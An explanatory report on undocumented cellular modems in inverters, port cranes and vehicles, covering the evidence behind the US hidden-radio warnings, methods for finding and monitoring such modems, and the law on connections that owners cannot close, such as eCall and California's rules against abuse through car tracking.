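The claim rests on two unnamed people, who told Reuters that experts who take grid equipment apart had found inverters containing communication devices not listed in the product documents. Only one of them mentioned cellular radios, saying these were among the undocumented devices that experts had found over the previous nine months in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Both said the devices could let somebody get around a firewall remotely, which suggests more than a short-range Bluetooth chip, but Reuters didn't identify the type of device in the inverters.

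The two people would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and Reuters could not determine how many products the experts had inspected. Without that number, nobody can judge how common the problem is. Ten unexplained radios would suggest a deliberate practice if they came from 20 inverters, but might be assembly mistakes if they came from 20,000. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters* (2025) that the story was "short on fact and long on innuendo" and needed more details and credible named sources.

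There was still reason to take the findings seriously, because the Department of Energy didn't deny them when Reuters asked. A spokesman said that manufacturers had trouble disclosing and documenting what their products can do, and that "this functionality may not have malicious intent". He seems to have known of undocumented functions but regarded them mainly as a paperwork problem.

The accusation named no manufacturers, so they could hardly answer it. Huawei, the largest inverter supplier, declined to comment. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "distorting and smearing" China's achievements but didn't address the technical claim.

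The claim became firmer as others repeated it. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), published the same day, opened by stating that "US energy officials" had found the equipment, although Reuters had attributed this to two people familiar with the matter. Some of those who repeated the warning also stood to gain from it. PV Tech quoted the head of the US solar trade association, who called the news "even more reason" for Congress to keep tax credits for American-made equipment.

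### The Department of Energy's inspection

The best later evidence is a Department of Energy analysis dated 20 January 2026. The department shared it with energy companies but did not publish it, so the public knows of it only through journalists who saw it. According to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar* (2026), the department's laboratories inspected about 30 inverters and found two whose communications differed from the official documentation. The department judged both differences "non-malicious" and "non-intentional".

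This partly supports the Reuters story, since two inverters did have communications that didn't match their documents, but it doesn't support the suggestion that somebody planted them. The two inverters may be among those the unnamed people described, but nobody can check this from either account.

Nichola Groom, who saw the analysis for Reuters, began her report by writing that officials had found no evidence of malicious equipment. But in the sentence she quoted from the analysis, the department reported only that it had found "no definitive evidence of intentionally introduced malicious wireless functionality in inverters examined", which could be true even if an inspector had found something ambiguous.

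Thirty inverters are also too few to rule out a rare implant. Assuming the laboratories chose them at random and would have recognised any implant, the chance of finding none among the 30 would be only about 4% if one in ten inverters on the market had one, but about 74% if one in a hundred did. The analysis is therefore good evidence that implants are not widespread, but it could easily have missed a few tampered shipments.

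It also seems not to address the most specific part of the original claim, that batteries contained cellular radios, because it covers inverters. Like the Reuters story, the published accounts of it name no makers or models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a technical report that identifies a commercial inverter or battery with a concealed cellular radio.

In June 2025 the trade group Green Power Denmark ruled out any link between the American inverter reports and a Danish case that had briefly looked like independent confirmation of them. The group also said the case didn't involve the solar sector, as pv magazine reported. In May it had said that unexplained electronic components had been found in equipment imported for Denmark's energy network.

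### Government warnings that trace back to the same reports

On 20 August 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration sent out a four-page advisory on solar-powered roadside equipment, including traffic cameras, weather stations and electric vehicle chargers. Reuters saw a copy, and TimesLIVE published its report as *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The advisory said that undocumented cellular radios had been found "in certain foreign-manufactured power inverters" and in battery management systems, the electronics that control rechargeable batteries. It warned of simultaneous outages and data theft.

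The advisory goes further than the May story, which didn't mention cellular radios in inverters. It cited federal and state-level reporting and national-level assessments, so it may have drawn on evidence that Reuters lacked. But the transportation department told Reuters that the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting", and the most prominent public report was Reuters' own. Unless officials release the other material, the advisory can't count as an independent discovery.

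It recommended taking an inventory of inverters, scanning for radios, removing undocumented ones and segmenting networks properly. A highway agency would need the inventory before it could learn much from the scans. Many roadside cameras and weather stations legitimately report over a mobile network, so a cellular signal beside one of them may be part of its normal operation.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) made a clearer mistake. Its *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01*, issued on 29 January 2026, describes the Reuters story as "corroborated by a U.S. Department of Energy report". The report it cites, Idaho National Laboratory's battery study, is dated six months before the story. The study's discussion of battery communications concerns poorly documented interfaces and direct links to manufacturers, which buyers may misunderstand or fail to monitor.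 That is a real problem, but it doesn't confirm that anyone found unlisted radios. The FRA also didn't mention the Department of Energy's newer analysis, which pv magazine had reported the day before the alert.

Some later commentary leaves out the uncertainty. Just Security's *Securing Solar* states that in 2025 investigators "discovered the rogue communications equipment" in imported solar components, but gives no new evidence. A reader of the highway advisory, the railway alert and this article might think that three organisations had found the same thing. When the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), restricted foreign-made inverters in July, it cited their remote connectivity and the lack of a secure American supply chain, not any discovered radio.

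### The modems on port cranes

The evidence about Chinese-built port cranes is better in one respect, because named investigators published a report about a named manufacturer. In September 2024, two committees of the US House of Representatives reported on cranes from Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC). According to their 51-page, Republican-led study, quoted in The Record, the cranes had cellular modems "not requested by U.S. ports or included in contracts". An earlier article in The Blaze, *Chinese crane company at center of espionage probe denies posing threat*, put the number of modems at more than a dozen.

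These modems come closer to the definition of an undocumented radio than anything published about a particular inverter. But a modem missing from the contract might still be documented elsewhere, such as in a technical manual.

The committees called the modems "a significant backdoor security vulnerability". They also said the modems "were intended for the collection of usage data on certain equipment", which is what a company would collect to plan maintenance. That purpose weakens the case for espionage, although a modem installed for maintenance can still give an intruder a way in. According to The Record, the study didn't specify the exact nature of the modems. Investigators would need to show what the modems sent, and to whom, to establish spying. They would also need to show that the modems could reach the crane's controls before concluding that the port's operation was under threat.

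Axios' *Why China hawks care so much about cranes* (2024) reports that the committees found ZPMC had installed the modems. This doesn't show who supplied them or decided to include them. The study also found that many contracts allowed other companies' internal components to be sent to ZPMC for installation, and The Blaze mentions equipment from the engineering group ABB. ZPMC may therefore have installed some of the modems as part of another company's equipment.

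Axios also reports that the committees found ZPMC had "repeatedly requested remote access". This shows that the company wanted a connection to port equipment, but it would have had less reason to ask if it already secretly controlled the cranes through the modems. ZPMC denied in a filing that it posed a threat to US national security. That general denial, like a general accusation, is of little use as evidence because it doesn't explain what the modems were for.

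### How to tell an innocent radio from a concealed one

A manufacturer might include a radio the buyer doesn't know about simply because it uses the same circuit board in several products, some of which need the radio. Commenters on Schneier's post similarly suggested that manufacturers save money by using one common chip with several kinds of radio built in. This explanation is more plausible for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which often share a chip with the processor, than for a cellular module, which is usually a separate part that costs extra.

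The radio may also belong to an optional feature. A factory can install the same hardware in every unit and activate it only for customers who pay for remote monitoring. The Department of Energy's analysis noted that documentation often lists only active communication features, so an inspector who opened the case could find a radio that the documents omit. Troutman Pepper Locke's *FCC Modifies Covered List Entry for Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) describes an inverter built to accept a communications part that isn't installed yet. An inspection on delivery would find no radio, but a technician could add one later.

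Finally, the manufacturer may use the radio for maintenance. Idaho National Laboratory says battery makers commonly collect data from all the batteries they have sold to spot early signs of failure or fire. Authorities have often required them to give such data to investigators. The Department of Energy also noted that contracts may let a manufacturer keep access for warranty or safety purposes "as required". A buyer could sign such a contract without realizing that this access might involve a modem.

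Each explanation predicts something that an investigator can check.

| Explanation | Component list | SIM | Captured traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared circuit board | The same board appears in a product that openly offers the radio | None, or never activated | None |
| Optional feature | The manufacturer's parts list includes the radio and its price list offers the service | Inactive until a customer orders the service | None before activation |
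| Maintenance link | The parts list includes the radio and a service contract mentions the access | Active, with the manufacturer or service company as the subscriber | Regular reports on condition and faults to that company's servers |
| Concealment | The manufacturer omits the radio even when a customer asks for a complete list | Active or ready to activate, but nobody admits to holding the contract | Unexplained destinations, or commands that maintenance doesn't need |

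The Department of Energy told Reuters that it was working on "software bills of materials", which list the parts of a program. These might reveal a modem's driver, but an investigator would need a hardware list to check the circuit board. Even a complete hardware list wouldn't reveal a hidden function in a known radio. It also wouldn't reveal the backdoor-like implants that Tom's Hardware's *Security researchers find surveillance implants in Chinese-made routers sold worldwide* reports, because they are in firmware.

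An active SIM is strong evidence that somebody intended to use the radio, but it is consistent with either a maintenance link or a concealed one. The name on the subscription is more informative. Captured traffic can show where the data goes, but a week without traffic doesn't prove that the radio is unused, since it might be waiting for a command. The mobile operator's records could show whether the radio had connected at any time in the period they cover. US authorities are well placed to get such records from American operators, but nobody appears to have published any for the inverters or batteries.

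Buyers can't always do these checks themselves. Idaho National Laboratory found that many supply contracts forbid integrators from inspecting or reverse-engineering the components they buy, even when the equipment comes through American companies. These terms may protect a manufacturer's trade secrets, but they also prevent the buyer from telling a spare radio from a planted one. EPRI, the US utilities' research institute, warns that communications may not be "visible to the end user" and has set up a project to evaluate two inverters in a realistic installation.

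The two inverters that differed from their documents probably had an innocent explanation, since the only people known to have examined them thought so. The crane modems and any cellular radios in the batteries are most likely maintenance links. This conclusion is weaker for the batteries because it rests on what battery makers commonly do rather than on a published inspection.

### Why an innocent radio still defeats the firewall

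Suppose a utility sets its solar farm's firewall to allow connections only from its own control room, but one of the inverters has a cellular module that the manufacturer installed to diagnose faults. Messages from the manufacturer's server bypass the firewall, as they did with the office's delivery robot, and can pass through the inverter's internal wiring to the computer that controls its output.

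The manufacturer's good intentions don't protect the solar farm if somebody breaks into the manufacturer's servers or steals a technician's password. The utility also can't ask for security updates to a modem it doesn't know about. If the inverter passes data between the modem and the solar farm's network, an intruder might reach other machines the firewall was supposed to protect.

Undocumented radios cause the most trouble in an emergency, when an operator wants to cut every outside connection. Idaho National Laboratory reports that the wind turbine makers Nordex and Vestas and the maintenance company Deutsche Windtechnik switched off remote monitoring for several days after ransomware attacks on their office systems. If some of the turbines had contained undocumented modems, those connections could have stayed open while operators believed the turbines were isolated.

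Some radios are more dangerous than others. A radio without power or a working subscription can't carry data until somebody activates it. The laboratory also recommends separating monitoring from control and using a one-way link, which lets measurements out but no commands in. A radio behind such a link could still leak data past the firewall, but it couldn't shut down the inverter. The laboratory lists Chinese products whose monitoring connections lack this separation, and says Tesla and some other large suppliers do separate the two. An operator who doesn't know a radio exists can't know whether it is separated from the controls.

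The effect on the grid depends on how many inverters an attacker can reach. The Department of Energy considered it unlikely that one compromised inverter would affect the whole grid. PV Tech cites an industry study in which an attack on 3 gigawatts of inverters could have "significant implications" for Europe's power system. Three gigawatts is the combined capacity of 12,000 large inverters of 250 kilowatts each, or 600,000 home inverters of 5 kilowatts each.

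An attacker could probably reach that many home inverters without hidden radios, because manufacturers already run documented services that connect to the inverters. One European inverter maker told PV Tech that "inverter companies could switch off the grid if they want to". An undocumented radio matters more at a large solar farm whose operator has blocked those services and believes the firewall controls the only way in.

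## How can an organisation find and watch devices that bypass its network?

To find an undocumented modem, the operator of that solar farm has to check documents, inspect the equipment, scan for radio signals or consult a mobile operator's records, because the modem won't appear in the firewall's logs. Documents and inspections can show that a machine has a modem, but finding out what the modem does usually requires a test network or a mobile operator's help.

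The table lists seven methods, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Mobile operators' records come last because few owners can get them.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement questions | Radios and SIM contracts that the supplier discloses | Anything the supplier conceals or doesn't know | Any buyer |
| Radio approval records | Approved transmitters, their frequencies and often photographs | Later changes, confidential documents, undeclared radios | Anyone with internet access |
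| Physical teardown | Modules, SIMs and antennas, even without power | What the radio does in use; differences in other units | An electronics engineer |
| Radio scanning on site | Transmissions during the scan | Silent radios; which device sent the signal | A technician, or specialists on a large site |
| Shielded room | Transmissions that must come from the machine | Modems that stay silent without a network | A test laboratory |
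| Private test base station | Destinations, times and volumes | Encrypted content; machines with a locked eSIM | A specialist laboratory, often with the manufacturer's tools |
| Mobile operator's records | Connections and volumes in normal use | Encrypted content; SIMs on other networks | The mobile operator, and whoever it gives access |

### Ask the supplier, then check the approval records

An organisation has the most influence over a supplier before it buys. The office with the delivery robot could ask for written answers to four questions:

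- Which radios does the robot contain, including inactive and optional ones?
- What are the identification numbers of its cellular module and its SIM or eSIM?
- Who holds the mobile subscription, and with which mobile operator?
- What stops working if the office disables the modem?

A reseller may not know about a modem that another company fitted, or may choose not to mention it. Written answers still help, because the office may have a claim under the contract if they are false. The office can also refuse any clause that forbids it to open the robot. Idaho National Laboratory found similar clauses in many battery contracts.

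The office can check some of the answers against radio approval records. In the United States, many products that transmit need a certificate before they go on sale. The federal *Equipment Authorization Procedures* (eCFR) require the applicant to submit test data, diagrams and photographs. The FCC keeps the certificate on its website. The supporting documents also go into the FCC's online database, according to training slides from the trade publication Interference Technology (2015).

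Anyone can look up a product in the FCC's database by its FCC identification number. A test report that covers 1,850 to 1,910 megahertz, for example, points to a cellular radio, because American phones transmit in that band. Photographs of the circuit board may show the module. If the module's number is hidden inside the product, the eCFR requires an outside label with wording such as "Contains FCC ID". But that rule is for unlicensed transmitters, such as Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, so a missing label doesn't rule out a cellular modem.

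The records have several gaps. The FCC's *equipment authorization and electronic labeling for wireless devices* (2015), a proposal to revise the rules, mentions existing practices that keep market-sensitive information confidential, so the most useful diagram may be missing. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, manufacturers can make some changes to an approved product without a new filing, so the unit in the office may differ from the one in the photographs. A European buyer can use the American records if the manufacturer also sells the product there, but the European version may contain a different module.

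The biggest gap in the FCC's records affects the equipment that prompted the warnings about hidden radios. For some products, the supplier can declare that they meet the rules and send the FCC a sample or test data only if asked. A manufacturer that sells an inverter as having no radio may well be able to do this. The records are therefore useful for learning more about a declared radio, but poor for finding an undeclared one.

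### Open the machine

An engineer who takes the robot apart can find a cellular module without the manufacturer's help, even if the module has no power or active SIM. The engineer looks for the module's label, a SIM slot or eSIM chip, and cables that lead to an antenna. This may take a few hours for a small device and much longer for a vehicle. It can also damage the machine or cause a warranty dispute, so an owner with twenty robots would normally open only one, which may not match the other nineteen.

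A teardown can sometimes also reveal what a device sends. Researchers working with the security company Rapid7 showed that someone with physical access to a device can observe the data passing between its main processor and its cellular module. Most of the devices they examined did not encrypt sensitive data before transmitting it. Rapid7 sells security services and so benefits from such findings, but they suggest that an owner could learn more this way than from the encrypted traffic at a gateway. The method would reveal much less about a robot like the Unitree G1, whose main computer encrypts its reports before sending them.

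An owner who finds the module still doesn't know whether anyone uses it. A teardown can also miss a radio that shares a chip with the processor, or a hidden function in the module's firmware.

### Listen for transmissions

A technician with a radio receiver can look for a modem without opening the device. TimesLIVE reported that the American highway advisory suggested spectrum analysis for the scans it recommended. Spectrum analysis measures signal strength across a range of frequencies.

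Whether a scan succeeds depends heavily on when it takes place. Suppose the office's robot transmits for 2 seconds every 300 seconds, and the technician listens for 60 seconds at a random time, using a receiver that covers the right frequencies and is close enough to pick up the signal. The scan catches a transmission if the technician starts listening during the transmission or in the 60 seconds before it. That is 62 seconds in every 300, so the chance of success is 62/300, or about 21%.

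Each scan therefore has about a 79% chance of missing the robot. If the scans are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.79¹⁰, or about 10%, so ten scans would find the robot about 90% of the time.

The scans must be independent because, if the technician scans exactly every ten minutes, each scan falls at the same point in the robot's five-minute cycle. All ten then succeed or all ten fail, and the overall chance of success stays at 21%. A single uninterrupted five-minute scan would be better than either approach because it always includes a transmission and takes half as long as ten one-minute scans.

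A receiver that can cover only one frequency band at a time is less likely to find the robot. If it divides a 60-second scan equally among five bands, it listens to the robot's band for only 12 seconds, and the chance falls to 14/300, or about 5%. Ten independent scans would then find the robot only 38% of the time. For a device that transmits for 2 seconds once a day, even ten full scans would succeed less than 1% of the time. The office would have to leave a receiver running for a day or more to find that device, and would still miss a modem that transmits only in response to an event.

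Companies sell equipment for finding cellular devices in buildings. Buyers should treat its advertised performance as the vendor's claim until somebody has tested it independently. The prison magazine Corrections Today (2016) warned that detectors for smuggled phones often reached prisons without rigorous, independent testing in working conditions. It also described a US government-funded evaluation of four hand-held detectors in a Pennsylvania prison.

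Two of the detectors searched for radio signals. They found every phone that was making a call, from 21 to 38 metres away, with no false alarms. When a phone was on but not making a call, they picked up its brief signals more often than not, but locating it was "virtually impossible". A robot that sends a short report every five minutes is more like the idle phone. The other two detectors searched for electronic parts or magnetic metals at a range of a few centimetres. They could find a phone that was off, but they would be useless on a robot, which is full of electronic parts and magnetic metals.

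The prison test is ten years old, and newer equipment may well be better. A buyer could find out by hiding a modem in a busy office, setting it to transmit for two seconds every five minutes, and asking the vendor to locate it.

### Nearby phones

If the scan picks up a signal in an ordinary office, it probably came from somebody's phone. If fifty phones in the building each connect to the mobile network every two minutes, they make 1,500 connections an hour, while the robot makes 12.

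The technician can't easily tell these connections apart by their identity, because a mobile network normally refers to a device over the air by a temporary number. *Enabling Physical Localization of Uncooperative Cellular Devices* (Oh, Bae and colleagues, 2024) reports that this number changes roughly every 15 to 30 seconds. The robot would probably have a new number each time it reported, so the technician would see what look like twelve unrelated connections instead of one device that connected twelve times.

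Signal strength can also mislead. Oh and colleagues measured a phone that transmitted about 29 times more powerfully at 110 metres from a mast than at 10 metres, because devices reduce their power when the mast is close. A robot near a mast may be harder to detect than a phone across the street. Many buildings have repeaters, which amplify and retransmit mobile signals, so a technician who follows the strongest signal might find a repeater in the ceiling instead of the device.

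The technician could use the robot's regular schedule by looking for a signal that repeats every 300 seconds, then switching the robot off to see whether the signal stops. Repeating the test several times would make coincidence unlikely. The test is much harder to do with a port crane or a solar farm that has to keep running.

A permanent network of receivers can estimate whether a mobile connection comes from inside or outside a site. Kotuliak, Roeschlin and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Phones Fast*, built one that monitors 4G and 5G connections from all mobile operators. Ten receivers on a site of about 250 by 250 metres monitored more than 100 cells, the areas that individual mobile transmitters cover. The system correctly classified 99.66% of 21,311 test connections from the team's own modems. An earlier version, with six receivers on a smaller site, was right 97.42% of the time. Most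 of the earlier version's mistakes were near the boundary, where the areas counted as inside and outside were in places only three metres apart.

This takes far more work than walking around with a detector. The team first had to train the system to recognise signals from each part of the site. Over six days, they recorded more than 100,000 connections using a backpack of modems that reconnected almost every second.

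Even a small error rate can cause many false alarms when there are many phones outside. In the larger test, the system wrongly placed 0.28% of outside connections inside the site. In a separate one-hour measurement of two 5G cells, Kotuliak and colleagues counted 9,106 connections. If all of them had come from outside, the same error rate would have produced about 25 false alarms in that hour, twice the number of connections the robot makes. The true number would probably be lower, because most phones on a cell are farther from the site than the test modems were.

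The system detects whether a connection came from inside the site, but doesn't identify the device that made it. The researchers tested it at two sites that ban mobile phones, where any connection from inside is suspicious. An ordinary office would have hundreds of legitimate phones inside, and the system couldn't distinguish their connections from those of a suspicious device.

The office could instead run the robot in an empty car park with mobile coverage and record for a day. It would have to leave all phones behind, because the team's receiver still picked up a phone clearly from about 100 metres away in an open field. The robot would use its own SIM and usual servers, so it should behave fairly normally. The recording would show when the robot transmits, but not where the data goes.

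### Build a mobile network in a tent

A shielded room or tent keeps out other signals, as the mine did for Ruter's buses, so any transmission a receiver picks up inside must come from the machine or the test equipment. This works well for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios, which often transmit even when no other device responds.

A cellular modem may not transmit in a shielded room if it finds no base station there. Kotuliak and colleagues explain that a device first searches for a base station and reads the settings it broadcasts, and only then transmits. A robot that transmits nothing in a shielded room could therefore still contain a working modem, so the laboratory has to provide a cellular network before it can draw a conclusion.

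A laboratory can use a private test base station to monitor a robot's mobile connection. If the robot connects, the laboratory can record which destinations it contacts, when it sends data and how much, much as a gateway would. But the laboratory doesn't have the secret key in the robot's SIM, so it needs either the mobile operator's cooperation or a robot that accepts a different SIM.

Bitsikas and colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston did this with the Tesla Model 3 and Cybertruck. Their study gives an idea of the effort involved, even with cars chosen for being unusually accessible. The product tester Consumer Reports provided the cars and the facilities. The team put each car in a full-size tent that blocked radio signals by about 93 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of roughly two billion. The tent kept out signals from commercial networks and stopped the team's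 own signals from interfering with those networks.

Inside the tent, the researchers built their own LTE network from software and programmable radios. They first observed how the car behaved on commercial networks, then checked that ordinary phones could connect to the researchers' network. They also programmed SIM cards with their own keys and entered the same keys in the network.

The team had to remove the car's roof lining to reach the slot for an ordinary SIM. They also disconnected the 12-volt battery, because the telematics control unit stays on when the car is off. They still had to disable the car's preferred eSIM with Tesla's service software, which requires authorisation and a subscription.

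The car then connected, and the researchers could see it exchange data with Tesla's servers, which Amazon hosts. It did so when they switched it on or off, loaded a driver's profile, operated the lights or moved it a short distance inside the tent. They also noticed that the car could stay connected when it appeared to be off, as Indstøy's team had found with the NIO.

Most of this traffic was encrypted with TLS, so the researchers could examine only its timing, volume and pattern. After all this work, they knew about as much as an office can learn from its gateway about a robot on the Wi-Fi. They could not see what the car reported about its driver or surroundings.

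The car also accepted text messages over the mobile network without showing them on its screen, and the researchers couldn't establish what it used them for. This matters to an owner because a manufacturer can send a machine instructions by text message. The researchers also couldn't always tell whether the modem or Tesla's own software caused a particular behaviour. They didn't test the cars on the road, for legal and safety reasons, so the results don't show what a car sends during an ordinary drive.

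Other makes would be harder to test. The researchers also looked at vehicles from BMW, Volvo, Toyota, Mercedes, Lexus, Ford and Hyundai, which rely on eSIMs installed at the factory. An outsider generally can't replace the subscription on these cars, and the screen shows little more than whether the car is connected. Without a valid subscription, a test network would receive only the first few messages of a connection attempt, before the car sent any data to its manufacturer.

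Even a successful test may not match normal use. A car that normally sends data through a private APN might fail to reach the same servers from a test network. Software can also behave differently depending on the date or place, as researchers say the Polish trains did, so a laboratory test could miss a transmission that happens only once a year or near a certain building.

The value of this method therefore depends on who pays for it and who can use the results. Testing would make little sense for the owner of one delivery robot, but a national transport authority could test one bus on behalf of every city that buys the model, then repeat the test after major updates. The Tesla researchers have published samples of their recordings, so other experts can check the findings without building their own tent.

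### What mobile operators can see

Mobile operators don't need any of this equipment, because the traffic already passes through their networks. They can observe a machine in normal use for months, with its real SIM and servers. Gegenhuber notes that operators rarely make such data public, so researchers who use it often depend on industry partners.

Mobile operators probably couldn't give an office a list of every machine that connects from its building. According to Oh and colleagues, the mast a device uses gives its position only to within about a kilometre, and more precise methods are optional and not available everywhere. A list based on masts would include the neighbours' cars, lifts and electricity meters. Kotuliak and colleagues add that every operator in the country would have to take part, because a device could go unnoticed if it used the network of one that refused.

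A mobile operator can trace a device's connection much more easily if the office knows the SIM's number, so the office should ask for the number before buying the device. The operator can then look up the subscription and check when it connected. But it may not be allowed to share what it finds with the office, because its customer is probably the manufacturer. The police may be able to obtain the records in a criminal investigation, but an office can't obtain them just because it is curious about its robot.

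Operators could also warn owners when something looks wrong. Indstøy told the Business and Trade Committee that Norway's rules prevent this, blaming conflicting regulations without naming them. These may include rules on the confidentiality of communications. If so, they would need to be changed carefully, because they also stop operators from inspecting everybody's traffic for other reasons.

Indstøy pointed out that operators already give customers some protection from mobile fraud, and argued for similar protection for connected machines. The level would depend on how much damage the machine could do, so a 2.5-tonne car would get more protection than a toaster.

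It is less clear how often an operator would recognise a hostile command. Indstøy's team identified commands by isolating a vehicle and studying it closely. An operator that only carries the encrypted traffic might be unable to tell an order to stop a bus from a request for its battery level.

Unlike the owner of a single machine, an operator can compare many machines at once. If hundreds of buses on a network suddenly contacted a server that none had used before, the operator could notice within minutes. A warning might come too late for those buses, but it could give other cities time to remove the SIM cards from theirs.

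Until the rules change, an owner can most realistically get the mobile operator's data through the manufacturer, which can normally see the usage records for the SIMs it pays for. The office could make access to those records a condition of buying the robot. It should ask that the mobile operator send them directly, so that the manufacturer can't edit them first.

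## When should a device keep a connection that its owner cannot close?

A connection that the owner can't close needs a stronger justification than one the owner can turn off, usually that it protects somebody else. An office that finds a modem in its delivery robot may have good reasons to leave the modem on. If those reasons concern only the office, it can weigh them against the loss of oversight and change its mind later.

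### What independent connections are good for

A mobile link works where the owner has no network. A crashed car can call an ambulance from a country road, and a battery-powered medical alarm can still send an alert when a power cut has shut down the home Wi-Fi.

Heart implants provide some of the best evidence of benefit. In the IN-TIME trial of 2014, 664 patients with heart failure had implants that could send daily readings over the mobile network. Medical staff monitored the readings of 333 patients. After a year, 10 of the monitored patients had died, compared with 27 of the other 331. But REM-HF, a 2017 trial with 1,650 patients in England, found no such benefit. Its staff checked the data weekly, which may have been too slow to help.

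Remote updates let a manufacturer fix a dangerous fault without waiting for owners to visit a workshop, which many never do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over its driver-assistance software and sent the fix over the air. The recall is a strong argument for remote updates but a weaker one for a separate modem, because Teslas usually download large updates over Wi-Fi. A modem matters most for cars that never park within range of a Wi-Fi network they can use.

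Theft is a clearer reason for a device to have its own modem, because a stolen machine is out of range of its owner's network, as the John Deere machines stolen from Melitopol were.

Driverless cars rely on a live link for help when a situation is unclear. A Waymo car, for example, can request advice from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark, and so many cars requested help at once that some stood still and added to the congestion. Even a short delay in the answer can therefore block a road. Waymo runs these cars itself, so the link does not reduce the operator's oversight.

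An independent connection can also protect the owner's network. If the office's robot uses only its modem, an intruder who takes over the robot can't use it to reach the office's laptops. This suits a small organisation with nobody to manage its network. But a separate Wi-Fi segment would give most of the same protection and let the office keep its logs. The benefit also disappears if the robot joins the office Wi-Fi to call the lift, because it then links the two networks.

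### A modem that sleeps until the crash

European law already requires cars to have one connection that the owner can't decline. *Regulation (EU) 2015/758 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) allows national authorities to approve a new type of car or light van from 31 March 2018 only if it has an emergency system called eCall permanently installed. The system must call 112, the European emergency number, after a severe crash, and people in the car must also be able to start the call by hand. Before the law took effect, officials in Brussels forecast that eCall would cut emergency response times by 40% in towns and by half in the countryside.

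In normal driving, the eCall system stays off the mobile network. The European Union's implementing rules require it to be unavailable for communication in its normal state. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/79* (2017) includes a test to confirm that the emergency centre can't reach the system before a call. While the modem is off the network, the mobile operator can't use it to locate the car.

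A call has four steps:

1. The car's sensors detect a severe crash, or somebody presses the button.
2. The modem registers with an available mobile network and calls 112.
3. It sends a short message, called the minimum set of data.
4. It opens a voice line to the emergency centre, and afterwards stays registered for a while so that the centre can call back.

The message can hold up to 140 bytes, about a thirtieth of the size of the office robot's status report. It contains the vehicle's identification number, type and fuel, the time, the position, the direction of travel and whether the call was automatic. It can also include the number of fastened seat belts. The regulation forbids the eCall system from sending anything else.

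The regulation also bans constant tracking. The system may store only the car's last three positions, to show where the car is and which way it was heading. Nobody outside the system may read them before an emergency call, and whoever receives the data may use it only to handle the emergency.

### What added services change

The tracking ban covers the eCall system, but most new cars also use the mobile network for other services. A car can therefore comply with the ban while a different service reports its location every few seconds.

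The regulation requires manufacturers to design eCall and any added service so that they can't exchange personal data. An owner who refuses consent to an added service must still get the full emergency service. But the regulation doesn't require a separate modem, and one telematics control unit often handles both, so pulling its fuse can disable the emergency call too. Refusing consent is safer, but the manufacturer may still use the modem for diagnostics or updates.

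Some manufacturers also offer a private emergency service, in which the car calls a company that passes the crash data on to the public emergency centre. Only one of the two systems may be active at a time, and the public one must take over if the private one fails. The owner can switch to the public system at any time. This choice affects privacy because the regulation bans tracking only in the public system. For the private one, it relies on the manual to explain the differences and on the owner's explicit consent.

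### When the owner is the one doing the tracking

The person who drives a vehicle may not be the person who consented to its added services. If a company owns a van, the company decides on those services, but they track the employee who drives it. Giving the company more oversight would give it a more detailed record of the employee's movements. The employee might also want the emergency call to work even if the company would prefer to disconnect the modem.

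Renters have a similar problem, which is worse if a previous renter still has remote access to the car. In 2019 Ars Technica reported that a man could still unlock and start a rented Ford from his phone five months after returning it. Later renters had no obvious way of knowing that he could.

The danger is greatest when one partner uses a car to control the other. *Senate Bill No. 1394* (California Legislature, 2024) describes abusers who use a car's app to follow their victims, lock the doors, honk the horn, record sound and video, or stop an electric car from charging. A victim may not know the car has an app. In such cases, the person in the car needs to close a connection that the owner wants to keep open.

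Since July 2025, the law has let a driver ask the manufacturer to end another person's remote access to the vehicle. The driver has to send the vehicle's identification number and proof of legal possession, such as the title or a restraining order that awards use of the car. A court order takes priority over a title in both partners' names. The manufacturer can't charge a fee or ask the account holder for permission, and must act within two business days.

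A driver who completes the request on a Friday may have to wait until Tuesday. The California Assembly's committee analysis (2024) warned that such a delay was too long for someone who needs the car to escape. The Markup's *Car tracking can enable domestic abuse* (2024) describes a competing bill, by Assemblymember Akilah Weber, that would have let survivors end tracking or remote control immediately.

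The final law, which Weber co-wrote, includes a switch that takes effect immediately, but it only turns off location access. A driver inside the car can use it without a password or proof of ownership, so it also helps somebody whose partner holds the only title. The account holder gets no alert, and only a driver inside the car can turn location access back on. The requirement has applied since July 2026 to existing cars that can receive the necessary software, and will apply to all new connected cars from 2028. Cars must then also show the people inside when somebody outside has used the remote service. The switch doesn't stop an abuser from locking the doors remotely, so the driver still has to make the slower request to prevent that.

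The law also leaves the manufacturer's own connection open, because its definition of remote access excludes the manufacturer and the mobile operator. A driver who uses the switch disappears from the partner's app but may still be visible to the manufacturer. If a thief uses the switch, the police might therefore still find the car with the manufacturer's help. But the open connection also means the law does little about the kind of data sales that GM settled over.

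The law excludes rental cars. Another California law restricts when rental companies may look up a renter's location, but it was not written to address previous renters whose app still works with the car.

### When a government wants to know where a chip is

The US Congress is considering requiring a device to check on its owner for the government's benefit. Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

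Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had worked with two colleagues to compare ways of checking a chip's location. They concluded that only physical inspections and "ping-based" checks are currently good enough. They also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

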